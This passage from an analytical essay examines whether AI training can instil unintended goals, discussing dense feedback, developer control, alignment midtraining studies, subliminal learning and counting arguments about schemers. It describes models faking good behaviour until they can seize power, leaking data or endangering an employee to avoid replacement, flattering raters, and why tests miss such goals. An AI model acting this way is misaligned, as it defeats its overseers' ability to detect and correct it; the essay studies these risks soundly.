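*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. Even if it does, irrelevant features cancel out only if they vary independently of success. In the maze where every door was red, the color was present every time the learner was rewarded, so repeating the training would have strengthened a preference for red as reliably as a preference for doors.

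### Feedback on every token

Developers can also make the feedback on a model's own attempts denser by having a second model, the teacher, grade each token. In the method that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the penalty for a token is

penalty = ln (student's probability) − ln (teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the penalty is about 2.3, and if they agree, it is zero. In one experiment, a model took 70 steps of reinforcement learning to reach a certain level in mathematics. The researchers then used this model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model, which reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps. Training the copy took 50 to 100 times less computing power overall.

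That gain is large, but only in how fast a model comes to resemble its teacher. If the teacher heads for red objects, a student that matches it perfectly will too. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) find that sparse rewards work best on models that can explore and discover better behaviour, while dense grading works best for compressing that behaviour into another model. If developers follow this division of labour, the sparse stage will determine much of what the dense stage copies.

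*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* points out that developers who want to exceed the abilities of existing models often have no stronger model to use as a teacher. It proposes instead using the written feedback, such as error messages, that many automatically checked tasks already provide.

Even a grade for every token may give little useful guidance. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examines a method in which a model with access to extra feedback grades its own attempts at writing programs. In 45 to 71% of cases, the token where the grader disagreed most with the original attempt was in something unrelated to the program's logic, such as a comment. That token was the main cause of the program's failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases. The grades were still useful, because replacing that one token and letting the model continue produced a correct program 9.9% of the time.

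### Two rules that fit the same data

More or better feedback would fix many of these problems. It would not fix the problem in the red-door maze, and a model with only two parameters is enough to show why:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ measure how much an object is like a door, x₂ how red it is, and *y* the reward for reaching it. In all the training data, x₁ = x₂ = *y*. The model's error on each example is therefore (w₁ + w₂ − 1)*y*. If the loss L is half the square of the error, the gradient is the same for both parameters:

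∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂w₂ = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)y²

Every step of gradient descent changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Suppose both start at 0, every *y* is 1 and the step size is 0.1. After one step the parameters are (0.1, 0.1), after two they are (0.18, 0.18), and they converge to (½, ½). If they start at (1, 0) instead, the error is already zero and they do not move.

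Both models fit the training data perfectly. But when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which stands for a door that is the opposite of red, the first predicts a reward of 0 and the second predicts 1. Parameters of (3, −2) would also fit the training data but predict 5.

The feedback here is about as dense as it can be, since every example gives the exact error and every step can correct every parameter. But a million more examples of the same kind would make no difference, because the model already predicts each answer exactly and so gets no new information from it.

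One different example is enough to make the model rely only on the door. Suppose the developers add a case with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and *y* = 1. With weights (½, ½), the model predicts 0, so its error is −1. The gradient is −1 for w₁ and +1 for w₂, and a single step of size ½ moves the weights to (1, 0). The improvement came from the choice of data, which developers control and natural selection did not.

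The same reasoning applies to a teacher who grades every move the agent makes in the maze. In the training mazes, each good move towards a door is also a good move towards something red, so the grades would help the agent reach the red door sooner without affecting whether it was pursuing doors or red things.

Sparse feedback is only part of the explanation in evolution, too. When sugar was scarce, faster feedback on the ancestral diet would not have separated a desire for sweetness from a desire for nutrition. The density of feedback is therefore not a critical difference between evolution and AI training in the case of the taste for sugar.

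Frequent feedback does make it reasonable to expect that AI training will leave fewer rare, detectable faults than evolution did, at least in situations like those the model trained on. Suppose an AI has a harmful habit that appears in one attempt in 10,000, and the automatic check catches it. In a run as long as R1-Zero's, the habit would appear about 530 times, and training could correct it each time. If a gene did harm in one life in 10,000, a population of 10,000 would see one case per generation, and chance could easily outweigh natural selection against the gene. But if an unwanted motive has produced the right behaviour in every attempt so far, training has had no error to correct.

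### What settles the remaining freedom

The skeptic's best reply is that training works even though the data never rule out every alternative. Countless rules fit any set of examples, yet trained models usually do well on examples they have not seen. They can do this because of inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. If training usually found a bad rule among those that fit the data, machine learning would hardly work.

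Broad data also leaves much less freedom in what a model learns than the two-parameter model suggests. A language model is trained on text about blue doors, red apples and people who ask for one thing and mean another. Features that always occur together in one set of tasks occur separately elsewhere in its training. Ord notes that for every subject developers had in mind, pretraining covered thousands of others, so progress on one topic usually came with progress on topics nobody had tested. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes reinforcement learning as then moving the parameters only a short distance, which would leave most of what the model learned from text in place. Morris and colleagues also cite research in which reinforcement learning generalized to unfamiliar tasks better than imitation did.

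This is a good argument, and it explains why language models cope so well with requests nobody planned for. But it depends on inductive bias and breadth rather than on the amount of feedback, so comparing bits with natural selection does not support it. An inductive bias can also favor the wrong solution. Many developers use a setting called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In the two-parameter example, it would gradually remove the difference between w₁ and w₂, so even a model that started at (1, 0) would end up close to (½, ½). The result would be highly predictable, but the model would still assign almost no value to a door that was the opposite of red.

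The breadth of a model's reading also gives more reassurance about what it knows than about what it pursues. A model that has read about blue doors can tell doors from red things, but if doors and red things always coincided in its training mazes, it could still learn to head for either. Ord expects models to gain less breadth as developers shift their effort to reinforcement learning, because the rewards cover only the tasks that developers choose. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* likewise describes large gains on the rewarded task with little effect on others, and adds that a small change to a large model's parameters can produce a large change in behaviour. Developers can rely less on a model's broad reading to determine its goals when more of those goals come from rewards on a narrow set of tasks.

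## Developers' control over data and rewards

AI developers train models with an aim, whereas natural selection had none when it shaped people. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, test the model in many situations, and train it again if they dislike the result. Nobody did this with early humans, for example by giving them contraceptives to see what they would do and then correcting their genes.

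This difference is the best candidate for rebutting the worry about misgeneralized goals, and not just undercutting the analogy. It should reassure even someone who has never heard of the analogy, because a fault is less likely to survive if engineers look for it and can repair it. In the two-parameter example, a single door that wasn't red was enough to make the model rely only on the door. But someone had to think of including that door and give it the right reward.

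### Tools that natural selection lacked

In his review of the 2025 book, MacAskill listed four things that AI developers can do and natural selection could not. The table applies each to the agent that learned to seek red things.

| What developers can do | In the red-door maze | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| watch the model in many situations, including ones meant to trip it up | try a maze with a blue door | nobody thinks of the situation where the goals diverge |
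| shape a single model step by step | add blue doors and red objects to the training mazes | the correction works only in similar mazes |
| look inside the network | check whether its choices depend on colour | researchers can't interpret the part that matters |
| train against a general desire to multiply or gain power | never reward the agent for taking over the maze | taking over helps with the rewarded task |

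Natural selection did the opposite of the last item, since it strongly favoured creatures that multiplied. This gives some reason to expect AI systems to seek power less than evolved creatures do, as long as the tasks that developers reward don't themselves require gathering resources.

MacAskill points out that developers, unlike natural selection, will aim for good behaviour in new situations. This undercuts only the analogy with evolution, because wanting a model to have a certain goal doesn't give it that goal. Any evidence against the risk of inner misalignment has to come from how well developers' tools work.

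Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compares natural selection to a developer who uses ordinary machine learning and makes no effort to prevent failures in new situations. Developers can do more than that with even simple precautions. If they wanted an AI to care about X, they could train it in situations where pursuing X requires different actions from pursuing other goals it is likely to learn, and in situations where nobody seems to be watching.

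MacAskill doesn't think his list makes the danger small. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high". He wants people to try many partial remedies at once, including slowing AI progress when AI systems speed up their own development.

### Breeding for friendliness

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, he imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. He thinks they would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of behaviour we see in humans today. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully and continuously, he thinks it might not fail until the people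 it bred had abilities far beyond those of present humans.

Christiano thinks docility is a much easier target than devotion to something as precise as genetic fitness. In his breeding programme, the breeders become more intelligent along with the people they breed, so they never have to judge anyone far cleverer than themselves. The AI equivalent would be using one model to oversee the training of a slightly more capable one. He sees nothing in foreseeable methods that would require a sudden jump from weak systems to very strong ones.

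In January 2026, another skeptic developed the comparison using dogs, which people actually have bred for friendliness. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. They also release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see a human face. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and most of the breeds that do were bred for aggression. Dogs don't pursue genetic fitness any more than humans do, but they turned out well by their breeders' standards.

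The same writer expects gradient descent to do better than breeding because it adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples, while breeders must wait for a useful mutation. A dog's genes also contain no concept of what people want from a companion, while a language model can describe it in detail. The writer accepts that a model can understand what people want without wanting it, but thinks good training can largely connect the two.

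The dog comparison is only partly reassuring. The writer imagines a superintelligent dog that fills the world with happy dogs and superhumanly good owners, and has no further use for actual humans. Breeders might correct this tendency by making dogs more intelligent gradually and checking the results as they went. But the example shows that being good company and caring about humanity's future are different traits, and breeders of ordinary dogs have never had to distinguish between them.

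A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, answered the breeding comparison with an example about tigers. A tiger is bright orange, but the animals it hunts can't easily tell orange from green. Its coat evolved to hide it only from them, so it could become very conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. Breeders miss things too, and the bulldogs and pugs they wanted came with breathing problems. The staff member expects more such surprises from AI, because a dog breeder starts with a familiar animal, while a neural network can turn out strange in many more ways.

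A critic replied that networks do not behave arbitrarily in situations nobody has checked, because gradient descent favours simple rules and developers can supply billions of examples of what they want. Language models learned English this way, though no breeder could teach it to a dog. The critic thinks the real danger is that developers don't know which examples would lead to the behaviour they want. This is the better account of how networks learn, but developers still face a hard problem, because a simple rule can fit all their examples and be wrong. If every door in the examples is red, "go to red things" fits them as well as "go to doors" and is no more complicated.

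Breeders also judge animals mainly by their behaviour. Developers have an advantage because they can look inside a network, but their methods so far reveal only part of what happens there.

### What tests can reveal

Testing works well for goals that affect behaviour fairly often. Suppose an unwanted goal shows itself in a fraction *q* of test situations. The chance that *n* independent tests will reveal it is

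1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that a single test reveals the goal, is 1 in 1,000, then 5,000 tests have a 99.3% chance of revealing it. But if the goal changes the model's behaviour only when the model could really take power, *q* is zero in every test, and running more tests won't reveal the goal.

Developers could try to avoid this problem by giving the system power gradually. One critic of the breeding comparison likens this to testing a possibly rebellious general by handing over one battalion at a time. The general has good reason to obey until the army is large enough to win. Developers could also stage a false opportunity to take power, but a capable system might recognise the trick.

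Christiano accepts part of this objection. Above some level of ability, he agrees, an AI with almost any motive would do well in training, because doing well would protect its influence over the world. But he thinks researchers can study this kind of deception before a failure would be catastrophic. The objection is therefore serious for systems that hide their goals, and for goals that make a difference only once a system has power. It has little force for a goal like the maze agent's, which becomes obvious in the first maze with a blue door.

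### Ice cream and reward

Pope's case for optimism relies on developers' control over rewards. Yudkowsky often cites ice cream as an example of what went wrong in human evolution. Nothing in the ancestral environment combined so much sugar, salt and fat, yet it fits our tastes better than the foods we evolved to eat. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope explains how the taste arises:

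1. Ancestors who ate food rich in sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children.
2. Natural selection therefore favoured brain circuits that produce a reward when a person eats such food.
3. A modern person tries ice cream, and those circuits fire.
4. The reward makes the person more likely to seek out ice cream again, so a preference forms.
5. Companies profit from foods that people strongly prefer, so they make more foods like ice cream.

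Pope's lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Without the reward in step 3, the preference in step 4 would not form. Suppose a learner's liking for a food starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the reward each time it eats the food. With a reward of 1, the liking rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, but with a reward of 0 it stays at 0 however often the learner eats the food.

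One reader asked whether this amounted to telling developers to "use the true reward function". The brain's reward circuits respond to sugar and fat, whether they come from honey or ice cream. Withholding the reward for ice cream would have required someone to recognise it as a problem and build that knowledge into the circuits. Developers can withhold reward for mistakes they foresee or notice, but not for the rest.

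Pope replied that he was arguing that the ice cream example shows reinforcement learning working normally, not proposing a method of alignment. He distinguishes unwanted behaviour that training directly rewarded from unwanted behaviour that arose in any other way, such as through a coincidence in the training data. Eating ice cream is the first kind, but Pope thinks most of the misalignment worth worrying about would be the second.

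Pope is right about the example, but by the same reasoning his advice has a limit. It would help to prevent reward hacking, but a developer could follow it perfectly and still train an AI with a misgeneralized goal. The agent in the red-door maze, for example, learned the wrong goal without ever receiving a reward for a bad action.

The advice is also hard to follow, as Pope admits. When the rewards come from a second model that imitates people's ratings, developers often don't know the "exact contours" of what that model rewards. They may discover that it rewards flattery, for instance, only after their AI starts flattering people.

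Christiano doubts that any reward function would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximize as hard as it could. He is most hopeful about reward functions that improve alongside the model. Another of Pope's readers argued that developers lose their advantage once an AI works in the outside world and keeps learning there, because they have then set only the mechanism that gives out rewards, as natural selection did. Someone replied that developers could keep the deployed system fixed, record whatever surprised it, and retrain it in batches. This would let them check the rewards before retraining, but the AI would learn more slowly.

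### Choosing what a model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much the choice of training text can influence a model's behaviour. They trained four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic text, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced risky choices. The systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic text and well in the other's.

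The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable option. In one, the choice was whether to make a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic text covered only some of the scenarios.

| Text about AI | Unacceptable choices, covered scenarios | Unacceptable choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% |
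| mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The effect persisted after further training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. The good examples worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the initial training.

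These effects were large and extended to scenarios that the synthetic text had not covered. But choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a model will do when it acts on its own. The training also did not protect models from becoming broadly harmful after learning from a narrow set of bad examples. And the study found that ordinary writing about AI made the models behave worse, which is a source of bad behaviour that has no counterpart in evolution.

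Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tackled the problem behind the red-door maze, where the training examples fit more than one goal. They trained two models on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, which could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American things. The first model had already trained on documents that explained the preferences in terms of affordability, and the second on documents that explained them in terms of American values. The first model went on to favour cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

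Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model that handles a company's email learns that the company may replace it, which it could prevent by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The researchers first trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, and then on short conversations that showed the right behaviour. One model's rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5%, and another's from 54% to 7%. Without the documents, but with written reasoning in the conversations, the rates were 48% and 14%. The conversations were quite unlike the email test, so the training had carried over to a new kind of situation.

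OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt from March 2026. OpenAI trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good or bad documents. It then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions. But in most tests based on conversations, the good and bad documents produced similar results, and both were at least as good as no documents. In tests of the model as an agent, neither kind of document made a significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have helped mainly by making the subject more prominent, regardless of how the AI in the documents behaved.

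Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training can undo the effect. Their models chose ships for trading runs, either to make the most profit or to follow a charter of rules. They trained their largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, first on 190 million tokens about following the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

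The model trained on the altered examples still endorsed the charter in conversation. It recalled the rules about as well as the other version and was about as likely to state a preference for following them over making a profit. A developer would have noticed the change at once from the model's choice of ships, but not from conversation alone.

The 164 examples had such a large effect because they distinguished between the two goals, as the single extra door did in the two-parameter model. A few examples can therefore correct a model's goal or spoil it, depending on how carefully developers choose them.

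The results were worse for rules that the researchers described but did not demonstrate in the final training. They gave examples of five of the charter's seven rules and then tested the other two. The largest model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had never been given the charter. This fits Pope's view that developers can teach a tendency better when they have more examples of it. He is optimistic because human writing contains many examples of people acting on human values. However, it contains far fewer examples of an AI giving up power it could have kept.

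Rewarding good behaviour directly may work better than describing it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen traits they considered beneficial in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They found improvements on dozens of tests, including some in subjects the training didn't cover, and the improvements held up under adversarial pressure. This is good evidence that corrections can extend beyond the cases developers train on, though it doesn't settle how a model would behave if it had real power.

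### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers can choose a model's training data without knowing everything the model will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before the training. A model with broadly harmful tendencies also passed those tendencies on through numbers, and the researchers called the effect subliminal learning.

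Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the same effect in ordinary prose. They told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. A copy trained on the paraphrases named dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The increase was still 18 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins. For wolves and elephants, the increase was only 2 to 3 points.

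van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original finding but got very uneven results. After training on number lists from a copy that they had told to love Donald Trump, one model named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians. The rate was 0.06% for a model trained on ordinary lists. Another model, Ministral 8B, was almost unaffected. Inspecting the data would not have helped much. Given one list from a panda-loving model and one ordinary list, a simple classifier would have picked the right one about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

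The effect has important limits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving copy mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them.

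Traits also seem to spread less easily between different models. In tests described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), number lists did not carry a preference for cats, dogs or tigers from one base model to another. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows seven traits through several generations of models. The traits generally faded or held steady, and in the rare cases where one grew stronger, the model's writing also got worse. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight new tasks tested, but also presents a way to detect and block it without harming performance on the task.

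Subliminal learning is therefore no reason to think that most training data hides dangerous traits, but it does mean developers can't rely on reading the data to find out what a model will learn. If they use one model to write training data for another, they also need to test the model that wrote it, as Gisler and colleagues suggest.

### How far control lowers the estimate

To correct a misgeneralized goal, developers have to notice it, find a fix that also works in new situations, and take the time to apply the fix before they rely on the system. Let *v*, *g* and *t* be the chances that each of these steps succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. If R is the risk when nobody corrects the model, then

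remaining risk = R × (1 − v × g × t)

In the earlier illustrative calculation, someone who dropped the evolution analogy still estimated the risk at 47%. Suppose that is the risk when nobody checks or corrects the model. The table shows how developers' control could change it.

| Developers notice (*v*) | The fix generalizes (*g*) | They take the time (*t*) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13% |
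| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 39% |

Contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1/6 would also lower the probability from 47% to 13%, so control can be a strong rebutting defeater. But a single weak step is enough to remove most of the benefit. Gillen thinks current methods are poor at spotting and patching faults, which amounts to giving *v* and *g* low values.

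The experiments support a high *v* when a goal affects ordinary behaviour and developers watch what the model does. They support it much less when the goal matters only once the system has power. The evidence on *g* is mixed. Li and colleagues' training carried over well to the email test, but OpenAI found little effect in agent tests, and Baines and colleagues' largest model followed the undemonstrated rules only about half the time. A fix that removes the visible signs of an unwanted goal but leaves the goal in place can also lower *v*.

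The value of *t* depends more on AI companies than on their training methods. Christiano notes that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not feel that pressure until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, even though researchers can still learn a great deal from experiments. On these numbers, someone who expects companies to test and correct their everyday products carefully could cut the estimate for those products by more than two thirds, but might hardly change it for the first system powerful enough to prevent later correction.

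## Arguments for misgeneralized goals that do not use evolution

Someone who gives up the evolution analogy needs other reasons to expect a model to acquire an unintended goal, and several theoretical arguments are meant to provide them. We can test whether an argument is independent of evolution by asking whether a researcher who knows machine learning well but has never heard of natural selection would have any reason to accept its premises.

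### What a training score leaves open

The argument behind the red-door maze applies to any method that scores a model's outputs:

1. Training selects models by their outputs on the training data.
2. Models with different goals can give the same outputs there.
3. So a good training score does not show which goal a model has, or how it will behave off-distribution.

This is the problem of underspecification. Hubinger and colleagues write it as two nested choices, where θ stands for the model's parameters:

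θ* = the θ whose behaviour π(θ) scores best on the training objective

π(θ) = the behaviour that best serves the goal encoded in θ

The model's own goal appears only in the second line, so training can affect it only through behaviour. Even when an observer could tell from the data which goal is being rewarded, training may not favour that goal over others. Suppose an agent earns reward when a lamp is on, and the only way to light the lamp is to press a button and wait ten seconds. An observer could tell from the records that the reward comes with the light, because it arrives ten seconds after the press. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can, so they will get the same score.

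Hubinger and colleagues also describe some cleaning robots that would all do well in training. One wants to sweep dusty floors, and would scatter the dust again so that it could keep sweeping. Another wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and would vacuum up the soil from a potted plant if it found one. A third wants there to be as little stuff in the world as possible, and cleans only because it wrongly believes that the dirt it collects stops existing. It would stop cleaning once it learned that the dirt still exists, even if it never left the room it trained in.

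Our imaginary researcher would accept both premises, since neither mentions biology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same puzzle as an objection to evolutionary theory. He argued that natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because where the dots are usually flies, both kinds of frog catch the same number. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that neither a frog nor a network contains a goal with such precise content. On their view, to say that a system has a goal is to summarize how it behaves, so training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations the system is likely to meet.

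That is a good reason not to picture a goal as a sentence written somewhere inside the network. But the problem remains, because the red-door agent still behaves wrongly. It walks past a blue door to reach a red object, and we can call this a mistake without a theory of the agent's goals. Belrose and Pope themselves consider it an open question which of a model's learned patterns will determine its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

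*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that under ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes average reward, a model can pursue the wrong goal and still be close to optimal if the training situations that would expose it are rare enough. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door of a maze, and the door is red in all but one of every 1,000 training mazes. An agent that seeks red things earns 0.999 on average, and one that seeks doors earns 1. If training stops once the agent is within 1% of the best possible score, it could produce either one.

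The paper proposes instead to minimize the largest regret across situations, where regret is the gap between the best reward available in a situation and the reward the agent got. The red-seeking agent has a regret of 1 in the odd maze, however rare that maze is, so it no longer comes close to the best result. The paper proves that a model which nearly achieves this minimum is robust to misgeneralized goals. In its experiments, current methods of this kind did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal. The guarantee also covers only situations in which developers can measure regret.

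Underspecification means that training can produce a wrong goal, and the 2025 result describes a condition under which average reward will not rule one out. Neither is enough to estimate a probability, because how often training produces a wrong goal depends on its inductive bias.

### Counting the goals that fit

One way to get from a possibility to a probability is to count:

1. Many different goals would lead a model to score well in training.
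2. Very few of them are what the developers intended.
3. So training will probably produce one of the others.

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019, roughly, that many wrong goals fit the training data as well as the intended one does, so most goal-pursuing systems that do well in training will have a wrong goal.

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined a version of the argument about schemers, an especially worrying kind of model that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer has to want the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself in order to score well. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it wants them over the long run and expects good scores to help it get them. Far more goals would therefore produce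 a schemer than a non-schemer.

Carlsmith rejects the argument in this strict form because it ignores how strongly training selects among goals. As Garfinkel pointed out to him, almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but that doesn't make cars hard to build. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

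Carlsmith keeps what he calls a hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves real weight. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants nearby for every Mexican one, that is some reason to think Bob went to a Chinese one, but he may simply prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith calls the argument unprincipled and informal, but says it is the one that moves him.

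Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems. There are 100 million problems of that kind and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to answer them all has more than 430 million digits. Almost every way that gets the 992 right gets most of the rest wrong, yet networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Training can also find the bad solutions. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new cases, the resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. Many of them were close to the good network that ordinary training finds.

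In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to those of creationists, who count the possible proteins, note that hardly any of them work, and conclude that life must have had a designer. Creationists go wrong by treating natural selection as a random draw, so evolution, the pessimists' favourite example, also shows how badly a bare count can mislead.

The result of a count also depends on what we count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we draw it. If we choose its two end points at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, it is 1/2, and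 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone describes the procedure, and the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings. Training adjusts parameters, and many settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model has 100 bits of memory. If a general rule for addition takes up 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ settings contain the rule. If a list of the training answers takes up 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ settings contain the list, however differently those settings behave on other problems. About a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as many settings therefore contain the rule as contain the list. Counting settings this way gives a reason to expect networks to generalize, as they do in practice.

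We can weigh goals in the same way. If a goal takes *k* bits to specify, its share of the settings is proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. An intended goal of 10 bits then has the same share as 1,024 rivals of 20 bits each combined. A few hundred of these rivals would together be less likely than the intended goal, but a single rival of 9 bits would be twice as likely.

One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting possible goals adds to the argument once those goals are weighted by simplicity. Byrnes thinks the counting and simplicity arguments are two ways of making the same point. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is", and a model built to the shorter one would pursue whatever happened to fill the blank, which could be any of an enormous number of things. If Byrnes is right, multiplying the odds by one likelihood ratio for counting and another for simplicity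 uses the same evidence twice.

Byrnes also pointed out that the number of goals that fit the training data depends on whether the model can scheme. A model that can scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so nearly every goal fits. An agent in a simple video game cannot scheme, so the only goals that fit are those that lead directly to the right behaviour, and there are far fewer of them. He agreed that if scheming is ruled out on other grounds, counting goals provides negligible evidence of disaster.

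For ordinary misgeneralized goals, such as seeking red things, the counting argument therefore adds little to the argument from underspecification. It does not come close to showing that a wrong goal is almost certain. A count that ignored inductive bias would also rule out speech synthesis and chatbots that follow instructions in languages their instruction training never covered.

### Whether the wrong goal is simpler

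If simplicity sets the weights, the question becomes which goals are simple:

1. Among solutions that score equally well, training favours the simpler ones.
2. Some unintended goal is usually simpler than the intended one.
3. So training will tend to produce an unintended goal.

The first premise has decent support. Experiments have found that networks fit simple functions to data more readily than complicated ones. Carlsmith adds that a model that uses fewer parameters on its goal has more left for earning reward. Hubinger and colleagues defend the second premise by noting that so many unintended goals fit the data that at least one is probably simpler than the intended goal.

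"Risks from Learned Optimization" also argues that training may favor proxies because they save thinking time. A robot that cares directly about clean floors can start planning how to clean them. One that cares about its owner's wellbeing first has to work out that clean floors contribute to it, and it may get this wrong. Training can save the model that work by building in the proxy, which saves more work in more complicated environments. Developers who penalize slow thinking to discourage a model from searching through plans could therefore make proxies more likely in any model that searches anyway.

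Carlsmith tried to estimate how much capacity a model could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept takes a million parameters, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer still needs the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to fake it. It can save only on the parameters that specify which of its concepts it aims at. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is a twenty-billionth of the model, and Carlsmith suspects that the real differences are also very small.

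Carlsmith also notes an odd implication: if training selected hard for the simplest long-term goal, it might produce a model that wanted to maximize hydrogen, even if all its training had been about gold coins. He is sceptical, and remarks in a footnote that this would fit evolution especially poorly, since human goals have a very intelligible relation to reproduction. A strong simplicity argument therefore doesn't depend on the human example, which is evidence against it.

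Belrose and Pope think that what is known about inductive bias counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to switch from good behaviour to bad when it detects subtle signs that it could get away with it. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at long chains of if-then reasoning. Both points could rebut the worry about scheming, but neither addresses the red-door agent, which needs no long chain of reasoning and makes no sudden switch.

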